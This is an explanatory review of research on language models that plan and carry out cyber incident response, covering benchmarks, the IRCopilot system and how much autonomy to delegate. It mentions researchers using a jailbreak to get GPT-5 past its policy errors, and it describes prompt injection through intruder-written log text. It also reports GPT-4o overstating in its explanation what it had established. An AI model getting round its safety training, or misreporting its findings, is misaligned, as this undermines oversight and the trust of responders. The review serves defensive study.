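# Language models for planning cyber incident response: what has been shown and what supervision is missing

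## How incident response works and where language models enter it

Incident response is the work of investigating, containing, removing and recovering from a detected cyberattack. In many organisations, this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems for attacks and handles alerts. People still do most of the work by hand, but researchers and security companies are now building large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, into the process. These systems read alerts and logs, work out what an intruder has done, and draft a response or carry one out. How much of this work an organisation should hand over depends on how well the systems perform and on who or what would catch their mistakes.

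### One intrusion, from alert to recovery

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) includes a small ransomware case that covers a whole incident response. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for them. Two subnetworks share a switch with a link to the internet, and every server runs the obsolete Windows XP. The first sign of a problem is a few lines from Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for suspicious patterns. Most are minor, such as one about a web message with no stated length. One includes the name of a piece of ransomware, CryptoDefense, and shows a server inside the network opening a connection to an outside address.

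Lines like these are telemetry, the records that systems produce about themselves, such as logs, network alerts and process lists. A SOC usually collects telemetry in one place with SIEM (security information and event management) software, which also raises alerts. The analyst on duty must then decide whether an alert has an attack behind it or is a false positive, as is very often the case. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, and other studies that put the share of false positives as high as 99%.

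The outside address is an indicator of compromise, a trace that suggests an intrusion. The analyst can look it up in threat intelligence, which is information from reports and databases about known attackers, their methods and their traces. In the ransomware case, the address belongs to a command-and-control server, the machine from which the attacker controls the infected one, so the ransomware is active. In their summary of the incident, Hammar and colleagues leave open whether it has started encrypting files.

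At this point a SOC may turn to a playbook, a predefined sequence of response steps for one type of incident. The reference answer for the ransomware case has six steps. Responders unplug the server and block all traffic to the control server. They search the switch's traffic for other machines contacting the same address. They copy the infected disk bit for bit, wipe it, and move every server to an operating system that still receives security patches. Finally, they restore the data from a trusted backup, reconnect the server and watch it closely. They must copy the disk before wiping it because wiping destroys the ransomware program and the encrypted files that an investigator would want to study.

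### The six stages and the NIST guidance

Each of those steps completes one stage of a six-stage scheme used in several planning papers. Hammar and colleagues based the scheme on MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of defensive techniques, and record progress as six yes-or-no values. The incident is over when all six are yes. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) and *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) use the same six values, and *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system organised around the same six stages.

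| Stage | What it achieves | In the ransomware case | Nearest place in the NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The attack can no longer spread | Unplug the server, block the control server | Respond: mitigation |
| Assessment | Responders know the scope and severity | Search traffic for other infected machines | Respond: analysis |
| Preservation | Evidence is safe for later study | Copy the disk bit for bit | Respond: analysis |
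| Eviction | The attacker has lost access and the malicious code is gone | Wipe the disk | Respond: mitigation, under the name "eradication" |
| Hardening | The same attack would fail a second time | Replace Windows XP | Partly eradication, partly Recover |
| Restoration | Services and users are back | Restore from backup, reconnect, monitor | Recover |

The stages are goals more than a timetable. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until it fails, a single well-chosen filter can contain the attack and evict the attacker at the same time. Against a patient intruder with several footholds, responders have to isolate machines, then remove malware and replace stolen passwords. The research groups also differ on whether a finished stage can become unfinished. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao and colleagues instruct their model that it cannot,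 whereas Jiang and colleagues let their system return to an earlier stage when new evidence calls for it. The second design is closer to real incidents. If a search of the switch's traffic turned up another infected server, containment would no longer be complete, even if the system had recorded it as complete.

The last column of the table refers to the US government's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. The guide uses six "functions", which are not the same as the six stages. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The previous edition, from 2012, drew response as a circle of four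 phases, from preparation to a review after the incident. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition recommends that organisations share lessons while the incident is still under way.

The NIST guidance also covers much that the six stages omit, including notifying regulators and customers, taking legal advice, keeping senior management informed, and asking each system's owners which services matter most. A planner that measures progress only by the six values could reach "yes" on all of them and still miss the legal deadline for reporting the breach.

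### Why response is harder to automate than detection

Software has sorted suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic for decades. Response is a different problem because the responder has to act on the network while still finding out what happened to it.

Responders know only part of the attacker's position, because alerts and logs show fragments of the activity. Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the hardest things to determine, and warn that a superficial search can leave the attack running indefinitely on machines nobody checked. Sometimes the evidence is gone before anyone detects the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review of investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). For one family of espionage malware, the figure was nearly 400 days. Many organisations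 delete logs after 90 days, so neither a human analyst nor a language model could identify the entry point of such an intrusion from the remaining records.

Responders also have little time, at least at the start. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells defensive software, measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another part of the network. For criminal groups in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. Kutscher reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median delay before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. However, such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations,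 according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Even so, no one can read an alert, weigh it and sign off a response in 27 seconds. But speed matters more at some stages than others. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao and colleagues note that isolating a machine may take a few seconds and forensic analysis several hours. Acting quickly therefore helps most during containment. The need for speed is a good reason to let software disconnect an infected laptop from the network, but a poor reason to let it wipe the laptop's disk.

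Response actions can also do harm. Isolating a machine, killing a process or restarting a service may shut the attacker out, but Jiang and colleagues point out that these actions can also interrupt legitimate services or destroy forensic evidence. Such harm to services, data or evidence is called collateral damage. It is one reason the NIST guidance asks organisations to decide in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and why senior managers may reserve decisions about critical services for themselves. Some of these choices have no technically correct answer. For example, responders who leave an intruder in place for a while may learn how the break-in happened, but may also give the intruder time to reach more systems.

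It is hard to tell whether an incident response has succeeded. A website coming back online is good evidence that an ordinary fault has been fixed, but it proves little after an attack, because the intruder may still have stolen passwords or a hidden way back in. Similarly, a command can run without an error and without helping to resolve the incident.

### What a language model adds

The established tools for speeding up response are playbooks and the software that runs them, known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). When an alert meets certain conditions, a SOAR platform can block an address, isolate a machine or revoke a user's access with little human effort. This works for routine events, but according to Hammar and colleagues, experts must write the playbooks and update them as new attacks appear and the network changes, and many playbooks prescribe steps too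 general to execute directly. For example, an analyst told to "contain the affected host" must still work out which host is affected and how to contain it.

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out responses many thousands of times, receives a reward when they go well, and gradually settles on a strategy. It cannot practise on a live network, so it needs a simulator that reproduces how the network reacts to both attacker and defender. Accurate simulators are rare, and a standard one, CAGE-2, covers only about 20 attacker actions and countermeasures. Even with a simulator already built, a common learning method needed some 10 to 20 minutes of fresh training for each incident in the experiments of Hammar and colleagues, which is long compared with an average breakout time of 29 minutes. The approach also loses information. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident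 Response*, Gao and colleagues object that it compresses logs and alerts into short numeric codes. In the ransomware case, the word "CryptoDefense", the most useful item in the log, might be reduced to a priority score.

A language model can read logs, alerts and reports as text, apply what it learned about security in training, and write its answer in whatever form the incident requires, including commands that a machine can run. It does not need a fixed menu of actions or, in principle, a simulator. When its knowledge is out of date, retrieval can help by looking up relevant documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Hammar and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data stop at 2020 and which encounters a vulnerability from 2021. It proposes isolating the machine when given only the logs, but proposes the specific fixes when also given a description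 of the vulnerability. A model can also work as an agent, using tools to take an action, see the result and continue. Some designs, such as IRCopilot, assign different parts of the response to separate language-model roles.

A language model can invent a response step, which a playbook does not do even when it is vague or obsolete. Such plausible but false or unsupported output is usually called hallucination. Over a long incident, a model may also lose track of what it established earlier, and an attacker can influence some of the text it reads. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for the failure to keep instructions apart from the data under examination. A log entry containing text that the intruder wrote is an obvious place for this to happen. Hammar and colleagues designed their method specifically to reduce hallucination,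 but they still advise that, in most cases, a person validate the proposed actions before execution. Nor have language models entirely removed the need for simulators. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao and colleagues test the model's commands on a virtual replica of the network before anyone runs them on the real one.

### Four degrees of delegation

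"Using AI for incident response" can mean very different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of them as evidence about another. Mohsin and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work to software that runs a SOC's functions with little oversight. For language models it is more useful to leave out the manual level, split advice in two and treat all unsupervised action together, which gives four degrees of delegation:

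- **Explaining an alert.** The model reads the Snort lines and reports that a server probably has CryptoDefense and is contacting its control server. People decide everything else.
- **Proposing a plan.** The model writes out the six steps, perhaps with the commands. People choose which to follow and carry them out.
- **Acting after approval.** The model has access to the firewall. It prepares the rule that blocks the control server and waits until a person authorises it.
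- **Acting alone.** The model blocks the address and isolates the server, and people learn of it from a notification or a later check.

A language model that diagnoses an incident correctly can still propose a destructive plan, such as one that wipes the disk before copying it. A model's score on explaining incidents is therefore weak evidence of how well it plans responses. The difference between the two tasks is easy to overlook because both produce only text.

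One system can also work at several levels of autonomy at once. In an example from Mohsin and colleagues, a platform starts isolating machines when it detects malware but waits for an analyst's confirmation before touching a critical server or a privileged account. For conventional software, Nelson and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, while incident handlers keep the ability to choose actions themselves. Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for the right amount of autonomy, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust that analysts place in the system, each between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Deciding by type of action seems sounder than using this formula, which gives full autonomy when trust reaches 1, however dangerous the action. Analysts may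 trust a system because it has a good record at blocking addresses, but that is a weak reason to let it rebuild the company's login servers.

Four layers of supervision can limit the consequences of a model's error. *Review* means a person checks the model's analysis or plan for errors. *Approval* means a named person must authorise an action before it runs. *Bounded scope* means technical limits on which actions a system can take, which assets it can act on, and how many. An *audit record* is a log, protected from alteration, of the system's inputs, proposals and actions, and of who authorised those actions.

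Review and approval often happen together, but they are separate safeguards, because a tired analyst can approve forty actions without reviewing any of them. Fewer safeguards apply before an action as more work is delegated to the model. A model that only explains or proposes can do no damage until a person acts on what it wrote, so review is the main safeguard. Once the model acts alone, review and approval no longer come before the action, so only the limits on its scope can reduce the damage in advance, and people depend on the audit record to find out what it did.

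## Question tests of whether models can read security telemetry

A responder who misreads an intrusion will usually plan the wrong response, so it matters whether language models can work out from telemetry what an intruder did. Since 2025, several research groups have published tests of this skill. Each test gives a model logs, or a log database to search, and compares its answers with known facts about a staged or recorded attack. The model only answers questions and cannot block an address or isolate a machine, which it could do in an executable test network.

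### What heterogeneous telemetry demands

Security telemetry comes from many products with different purposes and formats. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) uses a database of 57 log tables from a fictional company with a Microsoft cloud account. The tables record sign-ins and other identity events, what ran on each endpoint (a laptop or server), which emails arrived and who clicked the links in them, what passed through the firewall, and which alerts the security products raised. Each table has between 8 and 139 columns.

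The same employee can appear in these tables under three identifiers: a long user ID in the sign-in log, an address in the email log, and a security identifier (SID) in Windows. An analyst tracing that employee from a sign-in to a laptop has to find a record that contains two of the three.

Timestamps for the same event can also differ between sources. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) drew part of their test, AuditBench, from a public archive of staged attacks. The archive's official timeline often differed by seconds from its own logs, so the researchers had to match events by other details, such as process numbers and file names. A difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of two events and make the effect look like the cause.

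Security logs can also be too long for a model to take in at once. In one AuditBench scenario, a Windows logging tool wrote 1.78 million lines in three minutes, while many of the models tested had a limit of 128,000 tokens (fragments of words). Anand and colleagues first condensed the raw logs to 3,189 lines listing who did what to what, such as a process writing to a file. They then split the list into blocks of 400 lines and gave the model one block at a time. Llama 4 Maverick did better on every task with the condensed logs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did better with the raw ones. Because the logs are split, if an intruder steals a password in one block and uses it in another, the model never receives the two events together. The scenario also covered only three minutes on one machine, whereas Microsoft reports processing more than 100 trillion security signals a day.

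Missing records are the least tested difficulty. Test designers must know the right answer, so they tend to choose incidents whose evidence survives. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) state that they assume the evidence is intact and accessible, which a company that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot guarantee. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing the problem when they removed the alert tables from their database, as if no detector had caught the attack. The average score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 0.26 to 0.21 on a scale of 0 to 1. A model may also treat an empty search result as proof that nothing happened, but none of these groups reports measuring this.

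### Questions about evidence the model already has

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali et al., 2025), a joint project of Meta and CrowdStrike, tests models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first has 609 questions about malware. The researchers ran malware samples on an isolated Windows machine and recorded the processes, files and network connections that followed. The model reads that record to answer the questions. The second set has 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports. Llama models drafted most of the questions and answers, and security experts checked and edited them.

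A model earns credit only if it selects every correct option and no others. Random guessing would score about 0.6% on the malware exam and 1.7% on the reports exam. Models from the first half of 2025 scored between 23% and 34% on malware and between 43% and 53% on reports. The malware figures come from a revised edition, made after a Microsoft team found a bug in the test's code. These scores understate the models' ability, because a model that finds two of three correct options gets nothing. Still, an analyst who was wrong this often about what a piece of malware had done would need constant checking.

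Models that reason at length before answering gained much less from doing so on these questions than they do in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them on security reasoning. Cutting the malware records down to their essential fields made almost no difference to the scores. Shorter records could therefore save money, but the result also suggests that the models were using only part of the evidence. One question depended on a picture of a malicious QR code in a report. Six models answered it correctly when they saw the report as page images, but three of them got it wrong when they also had the extracted text.

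The records are also too long for some models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives no malware scores for its models because the prompts run to as many as 128,000 tokens, and the models were trained on at most 8,000 at a time. This is an obstacle for an organisation that wants to run a small model on its own machines so that its logs stay in-house.

SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, dismisses the format as "Defender Tasks Turned into Exams" in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*. The criticism is fair, and Deason and colleagues concede much of it. Multiple choice doesn't test free-form answers or the decision about when to act, and they warn against reading a score as a forecast of accuracy in a working SOC. The test also supplies the relevant record and the right question, and finding these is a large part of the work in an investigation.

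### Searching a database for the answer

In ExCyTIn-Bench the model has to find the evidence itself. Wu and colleagues staged eight attacks on the fictional company, each a copy of a real one, including a ransomware campaign and a takeover of business email accounts. For each attack they drew a graph that links every alert to the accounts, machines, addresses and files it mentions. To make each question, they picked two alerts and had a language model give the first as background and ask for a detail attached to the second. The shortest path between the two alerts is the reference solution. The graphs allow up to 7,542 questions, and the test uses 589 of them.

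The model works as an agent. It writes a database query, reads the result and writes another, up to 25 times, without a list of the tables or their columns unless it asks for one. In one worked example, someone signed in from an anonymous internet address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, as part of a larger incident. The question is which account, by SID, was involved in a suspicious inbox rule. (Intruders who take over a mailbox often set up rules that hide or forward messages.) GPT-4o took sixteen steps, and these are the ones that mattered:

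| Table searched | Searched for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | The address, at the exact second | An error over a column name, then no records |
| Sign-ins | The address, at any time that day | A user ID |
| Emails | That user ID | The user's email records |
| Actions on delivered emails | The user's email address | A message ID |
| Alert evidence | That message ID | An alert ID |
| Alert descriptions | That alert ID | A potentially malicious link click |
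| Alert evidence | The same alert ID | An account SID |

GPT-4o reached the correct SID through an alert about a click on a malicious link, but it never found the inbox rule. It assumed that the same account was behind both, and its closing explanation described the SID as belonging to the account involved in the rule. The reference solution is much shorter, going from the address to the user ID and then to the SID. GPT-4o's answer is good enough for a responder who only wants to lock the account. A responder who has to delete the rule and find out which messages it hid would still have most of the investigation to do, and the agent's explanation could lead them to think it was finished.

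A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong one can earn partial credit, with 0.4 for the last intermediate step of the reference solution, 0.16 for the step before it, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the highest average score at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. The median of the 19 models was about 0.30. Because wrong answers can earn partial credit, at most 61% of Opus 4.5's answers were correct, and probably fewer. GPT-4o scored 0.293, so the top score roughly doubled in the eighteen months between the two releases, and models newer than Opus 4.5 probably do better.

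GPT-4o, which judged the answers, was lenient in accepting a submission that named two accounts when only one was right. The security experts whom Wu and colleagues consulted agreed with that decision because narrowing an investigation to two suspects is useful. The answer is much less useful for incident response if the next step is to disable both accounts, because one belongs to an innocent employee.

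The models had the most trouble querying the database. Across models, the share of queries that succeeded correlated strongly with the final score (0.86). Weaker models also tended to submit an answer too early. Allowing GPT-4o three attempts raised its average score to 0.563 with the better prompts, but that procedure uses the score to decide whether to try again, which would be impossible in a real incident because there is no score.

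When Wu and colleagues left only the alert tables in the database, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.46, partly because the questions come from those tables. The rise also means that a good score shows skill at connecting alerts that existing detectors have raised, and is weaker evidence that the agent could find an intruder they missed. Microsoft's follow-up test, *CTI-REALM* by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, comes closer to testing that second ability. Agents read threat intelligence and write new detection rules, which the researchers check against emulated attacks on Linux machines and cloud services.

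### When nobody has said there was an attack

Every question of this kind contains a hint. The phrase "a security incident was detected", for example, reveals that there is something to find, whereas most new alerts that analysts examine are false positives.

Jajodia and colleagues tried to remove hints from the wording of the questions. They collected 25 exercises from public training sites, about twice as many scenarios as in the test set for IRCopilot. The exercises have 229 questions about network recordings, memory images, malicious files and phishing emails. One original question asked which address was responsible for the port scan, a probe for open services. The new version asks whether there is any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible. This is an improvement, but a model can still guess from the mention of port scanning that it occurred, and all 25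 exercises contain an attack.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 about 81%, but Sonnet 4.5 got every question right in only 8 of the 25 scenarios and GPT-5 in only 5. Each scenario has roughly nine questions, so if mistakes were random, each model would have gotten about four scenarios fully right. The mistakes therefore cluster within scenarios. Both models failed most often because one answer depended on another. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network recording also fails every later question about that PDF. The whole-scenario result matters more for planning, because a plan based on even one wrong answer may leave the intruder a way back in.

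The models' failures have also changed, not entirely for the better. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1%, and most of its failures were wrong answers. When an agent gives up, the analyst knows to take over, but someone has to catch a confident wrong answer. GPT-5 also ran into policy-violation errors on some exercises. The researchers got it to finish with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, but a SOC could hardly rely on that during an incident.

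Jajodia and colleagues added 135 network alerts, 80 of them false, and report that the four models they tried did well at telling real from false. Anand and colleagues got less reassuring results with AuditBench, which uses logs from individual machines. It has 51 scenarios, 15 of them entirely harmless, including five that a recent research detector had wrongly flagged. On the scenarios from the public archive, all five models recognised all five attacks in the alert-sorting task. However, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless blocks of log lines, Llama 4 Maverick 17%, and the two Gemini 2.5 models about 80%.

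Even an 8% false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC receives 4,484 alerts a day, a figure from a global study cited by Mohsin and colleagues, and 99% of them are false. A model that caught every real attack and wrongly flagged 8% of the false alerts would pass on about 45 real alerts and 355 false ones. Cutting 4,484 alerts to about 400 would help analysts, but if the model isolated a machine for every alert it flagged, nearly nine in ten isolations would hit a machine with nothing wrong with it. This calculation is only illustrative, since AuditBench counts blocks of log lines, not alerts. It also assumes perfect detection, and catching five attacks out of five is weak evidence for that, because a model that catches only 55% of attacks would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

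Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared, and in 18 of them the models had relied heavily on names. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence" of an attack, although the archive labels the activity as harmless. The models' explanations for these mistakes are worded as confidently as their correct ones, so an analyst cannot use the tone to tell them apart. Names are also the easiest thing for an intruder to change. AuditBench includes no attacks designed to fool a language model, but an intruder may well be able to make a malicious task look harmless to a model by naming it something like "printer_update".

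Most of the other mistakes were each made by only one or two models, so Anand and colleagues suggested combining several models to reduce false alarms. But a vote would also discard real attacks that only one model notices, and on some tasks the models already detect few attacks. When they had to find an intruder's moves from one machine to another in the archive's logs, the best model found 7 of 19.

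In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), the agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records, with no question to guide it, and has to flag the time of every malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to flag at least half of the events in each category of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 did this in 5 of 13 categories and the other four models did it in none, so no model passed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of the 11 models in a later round passed either.

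This task demands more than incident response does. A responder who finds three of an intruder's hundred actions may know which machine to isolate, and can search outwards from there. But the gap between 3.8% and the scores above is too wide for strict marking alone to explain, so some of it must come from the help that a question provides. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) also suggests that guidance helps, reporting better results when models follow a standard sequence of steps than when they reason freely.

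Simbian, which made the Cyber Defense Benchmark, sells software that guides models through this kind of work, so it gains from showing that models fail without guidance. SecurityBrief US quotes its claim that models with such software reach 95% accuracy at customers' sites. Accuracy is the wrong measure for this job because, where 95% of alerts are false, a program that dismissed every alert would be 95% accurate and would never catch an intruder.

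## A language-model response team tested on hands-on exercises

IRCopilot is a program that makes one language model play four roles in a response team. Its developers released it in May 2025, along with a benchmark built from hands-on security exercises. In the question tests, a model either received the evidence or had a database to search, whereas IRCopilot has to investigate a whole compromised computer. It proposes a command, a person types it, and IRCopilot reads the output and proposes the next one, until it has found everything the exercise requires.

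### Four sessions and one shared plan

The developers modelled the system on human response teams, in which a leader divides the work, assigns the tasks and revises the plan as results come in. The Planner fills the leader's role, keeping a written plan and picking the next task from it. The Generator turns that task into detailed steps, and then into commands that suit the machine's operating system. After the person runs the commands, the Analyst reads the output and updates the plan with anything worth following up. The Reflector checks the work of the other three.

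Each role runs in a separate session, with its own instructions and conversation history. In one long chat, pages of log output and failed commands would take some of the model's attention away from the plan. The Generator is instructed to ignore everything except its current task.

The written plan is the Incident Response Tree, a numbered outline of nested tasks. PentestGPT, a system that guides simulated attacks, uses a similar tree. The first part of IRCopilot's version lists objectives, such as finding the attacker's address. If the objectives don't make clear where to look, the Planner adds a second part with standard lines of inquiry, in a priority order based on expert advice: the history of typed commands, sensitive directories, and system logs. Every task has a status of "To-do", "Completed" or "N/A". The Planner must not mark an objective "N/A", so it cannot drop a question because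 the answer is hard to find. Its prompt also requires it to leave unverified information out of the tree.

Because the tree is ordinary text that the model keeps rewriting, a mistake in one version can carry into all later ones. The Reflector therefore checks each new version for irrelevant tasks and for changes to the main objectives. If it finds a problem, it triggers a rollback, and the Planner has to work out the tree again. The rollback only undoes changes to the plan, so it can't restore a log that a bad command has deleted from the computer under investigation.

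### One cycle on the Nacos machine

The developers illustrate the process with an exercise from XuanJi, a Chinese training platform that rents out compromised machines for practice. The machine in this exercise runs Nacos, a program that stores other programs' settings. According to its official documentation, the default setup requires no login, which can expose those settings to outsiders. The objectives include finding the attacker's address and the changed administrator password in plain text.

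The example starts partway through the investigation. The search of sensitive directories has found several database files. IRCopilot has finished with one, nacos-mysql.sql, but has not yet read another, schema.sql. It also has yet to check the command history and the basic system information.

1. The Planner gives priority to the newest tasks, so it can take schema.sql before going back to the command history. It passes this one task to the Generator with a short description.
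2. The Generator writes out the steps and a command for displaying the file. It puts the command between dollar signs so that the program can pick it out of the surrounding text.
3. The Reflector checks the Planner's decision and the Generator's command.
4. The person runs the command and gives the output to IRCopilot.
5. The Analyst compares several possible interpretations of the output (a technique known as "tree of thoughts"), records the result and adds new tasks if the output suggests any.
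6. The Planner updates the tree, the Reflector checks it again, and the next cycle begins.

One result in the example tree starts with `$2a$10$`, the usual opening of a password hash made with a method called bcrypt. Source code reproduced on Tencent Cloud confirms that Nacos uses bcrypt for its passwords. Someone with the hash can check a guess at the password but can't directly convert the hash back into it. Reading the file therefore completes that task but not the objective, which is to find the plain-text password. A model that tracked only finished tasks might easily miss that difference.

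However, GPT-4o finished the same six sub-tasks on this machine without IRCopilot, in an average of 76 seconds of model time compared with 119 seconds for IRCopilot. The example illustrates how the system works, but it gives no evidence that the system helps.

### The benchmark and where plain models failed

Three security experts chose the benchmark's twelve machines from XuanJi and two other training platforms, TryHackMe and ZGSF. They rated three machines easy, six medium and three hard, and divided the work into 130 sub-tasks based on the NIST guidance. They solved the exercises themselves and adjusted the sub-tasks where more than one route led to the answer. A model completes a machine only if it completes all of its sub-tasks.

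The 27 categories of sub-task run from listing open network ports to restoring data, and most of them involve investigation. Some individual exercises emphasize investigation even more. A public walkthrough by tao0845, *mysql应急响应 ssh账号 root 密码 xjmysql*, covers a XuanJi exercise about a compromised database server. The player has to report a string from the first malicious script, the address that the intruder's remote connection went to, an MD5 hash (a short code computed from a piece of text) of the full path to the file that gave the intruder higher privileges, and the privileges obtained. All four questions are about what had already happened, and a player could answer them without removing the script or closing the hole that let the intruder in.

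Before building IRCopilot, the developers gave the twelve machines to five ordinary models, with an expert typing the commands. They later repeated the test with IRCopilot:

| Model | Machines completed alone | Sub-tasks completed alone | Sub-tasks with IRCopilot, relative to the model alone | Approximate number with IRCopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 of 12 | 76 of 130 | 150% | 114 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 85 | 138% | 117 |
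| GPT-4o | 3 | 94 | 136% | 128 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 108 | 119% | 128 or 129 |
| o1 | 5 | 113 | 114% | 129 |

GPT-4o completed 72% of the sub-tasks but only a quarter of the machines, because missing a single sub-task fails the whole machine. As with the whole-scenario scores of Jajodia and colleagues, the share of machines completed matters more for incident response than the share of sub-tasks completed.

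On average, the models completed 73% of the sub-tasks on easy machines, 75% on medium ones and 71% on hard ones. The developers write that the models did worse on hard machines, but their table barely supports this. DeepSeek-V3 even did better on the hard machines (69%) than on the easy ones (56%). Expert judgments of difficulty were evidently a poor guide to how well these models would do.

The developers also went through all 174 failed sub-tasks by hand to identify the cause:

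| Cause of failure | All five models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 74 | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong command | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Important information overlooked | 24 | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong guidance | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Result misinterpreted | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier context lost | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Wrong strategy accounts for 43% of the failures and lost context for only 7%. This suggests that a written plan would help mainly by making the model work in a sensible order, and less by helping it remember.

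The developers' example of a wrong strategy comes from a Linux exercise that asks for a "flag", a string hidden on the machine for players to find. The models proposed searching the disk, memory and network traffic for the word "flag" rather than following the intruder's traces. IRCopilot starts with the command history, and its Planner has instructions to avoid broad search commands such as `find` and `grep`. In an exercise, that rule makes the model investigate rather than search for the flag directly. But real servers have no flags, and a responder who has found one malicious file may well need `find` to look for copies of it. Some of IRCopilot's improvement may therefore come from being better at exercises.

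A wrong command can also do harm that is harder to notice. In another exercise, the models suggested `net user` to find hidden accounts on a Windows machine, but this command gives an incomplete list. It runs without an error, so a person who doesn't know its limits could conclude that the intruder left no hidden account. IRCopilot gets the answer from the Windows registry or a different command.

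### What the 150% refers to

The developers' summary reports "sub-task completion rates of 150%, 138%, 136%, 119%, and 114%". Each figure is IRCopilot's score divided by the score of the same model working alone, not the share of sub-tasks completed. The largest therefore belongs to GPT-4, the weakest model in the test.

The absolute numbers are easier to interpret and still impressive. With GPT-4o, IRCopilot completed 128 sub-tasks, compared with 94 for GPT-4o alone and 113 for o1 alone, the stronger model. The two sub-tasks it missed probably belong to the two machines that IRCopilot never completed in later runs. If so, it completed ten of the twelve machines, compared with three for GPT-4o alone.

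The ratios shrink as the models improve, but that doesn't prove that better models benefit less. On its own, o1 completed 113 sub-tasks, so its ratio could not exceed 115%, and it reached 114%. The benchmark therefore left almost no room to measure a larger benefit.

The developers studied failures on the twelve machines, designed IRCopilot to prevent them, and then measured the improvement on the same twelve. The rule against `find` and `grep`, for example, addresses a mistake made on one of them. This test can show that the repairs work, but the system may do worse on unfamiliar machines.

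Because of the extra checking, IRCopilot took about 35 minutes in total to generate its answers for the twelve machines, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. For one ransomware exercise, the developers describe a 15% gain in accuracy for a 20% increase in time, but their table shows six completed sub-tasks instead of four, a 50% gain, and a 35% increase in time. They also tried adding retrieval, but it made the system slower without the improvement they had hoped for.

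Working through a benchmark machine with GPT-4o cost 23 to 78 US cents. Using o1 raised the cost to roughly $2 to $6.50 and added only one completed sub-task. The times exclude running the commands and copying the output back. The developers say IRCopilot is still faster than traditional manual response, but they did not time people on the same machines.

### Thirty-five machines, five attempts each

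The developers then ran IRCopilot with GPT-4o five times on each of 35 machines from the three platforms. They counted a machine as solved if at least one of the five runs completed the whole exercise. By that rule, their tables show that IRCopilot solved 28 machines, or 80%. Counting every run gives a lower figure:

| Difficulty | Machines | Solved at least once | Solved all five times | Successful runs |
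|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 11 | 7 | 50 of 55 (91%) |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 4 | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| Hard | 6 | 3 | 2 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Total | 35 | 28 | 13 | 118 of 175 (67%) |

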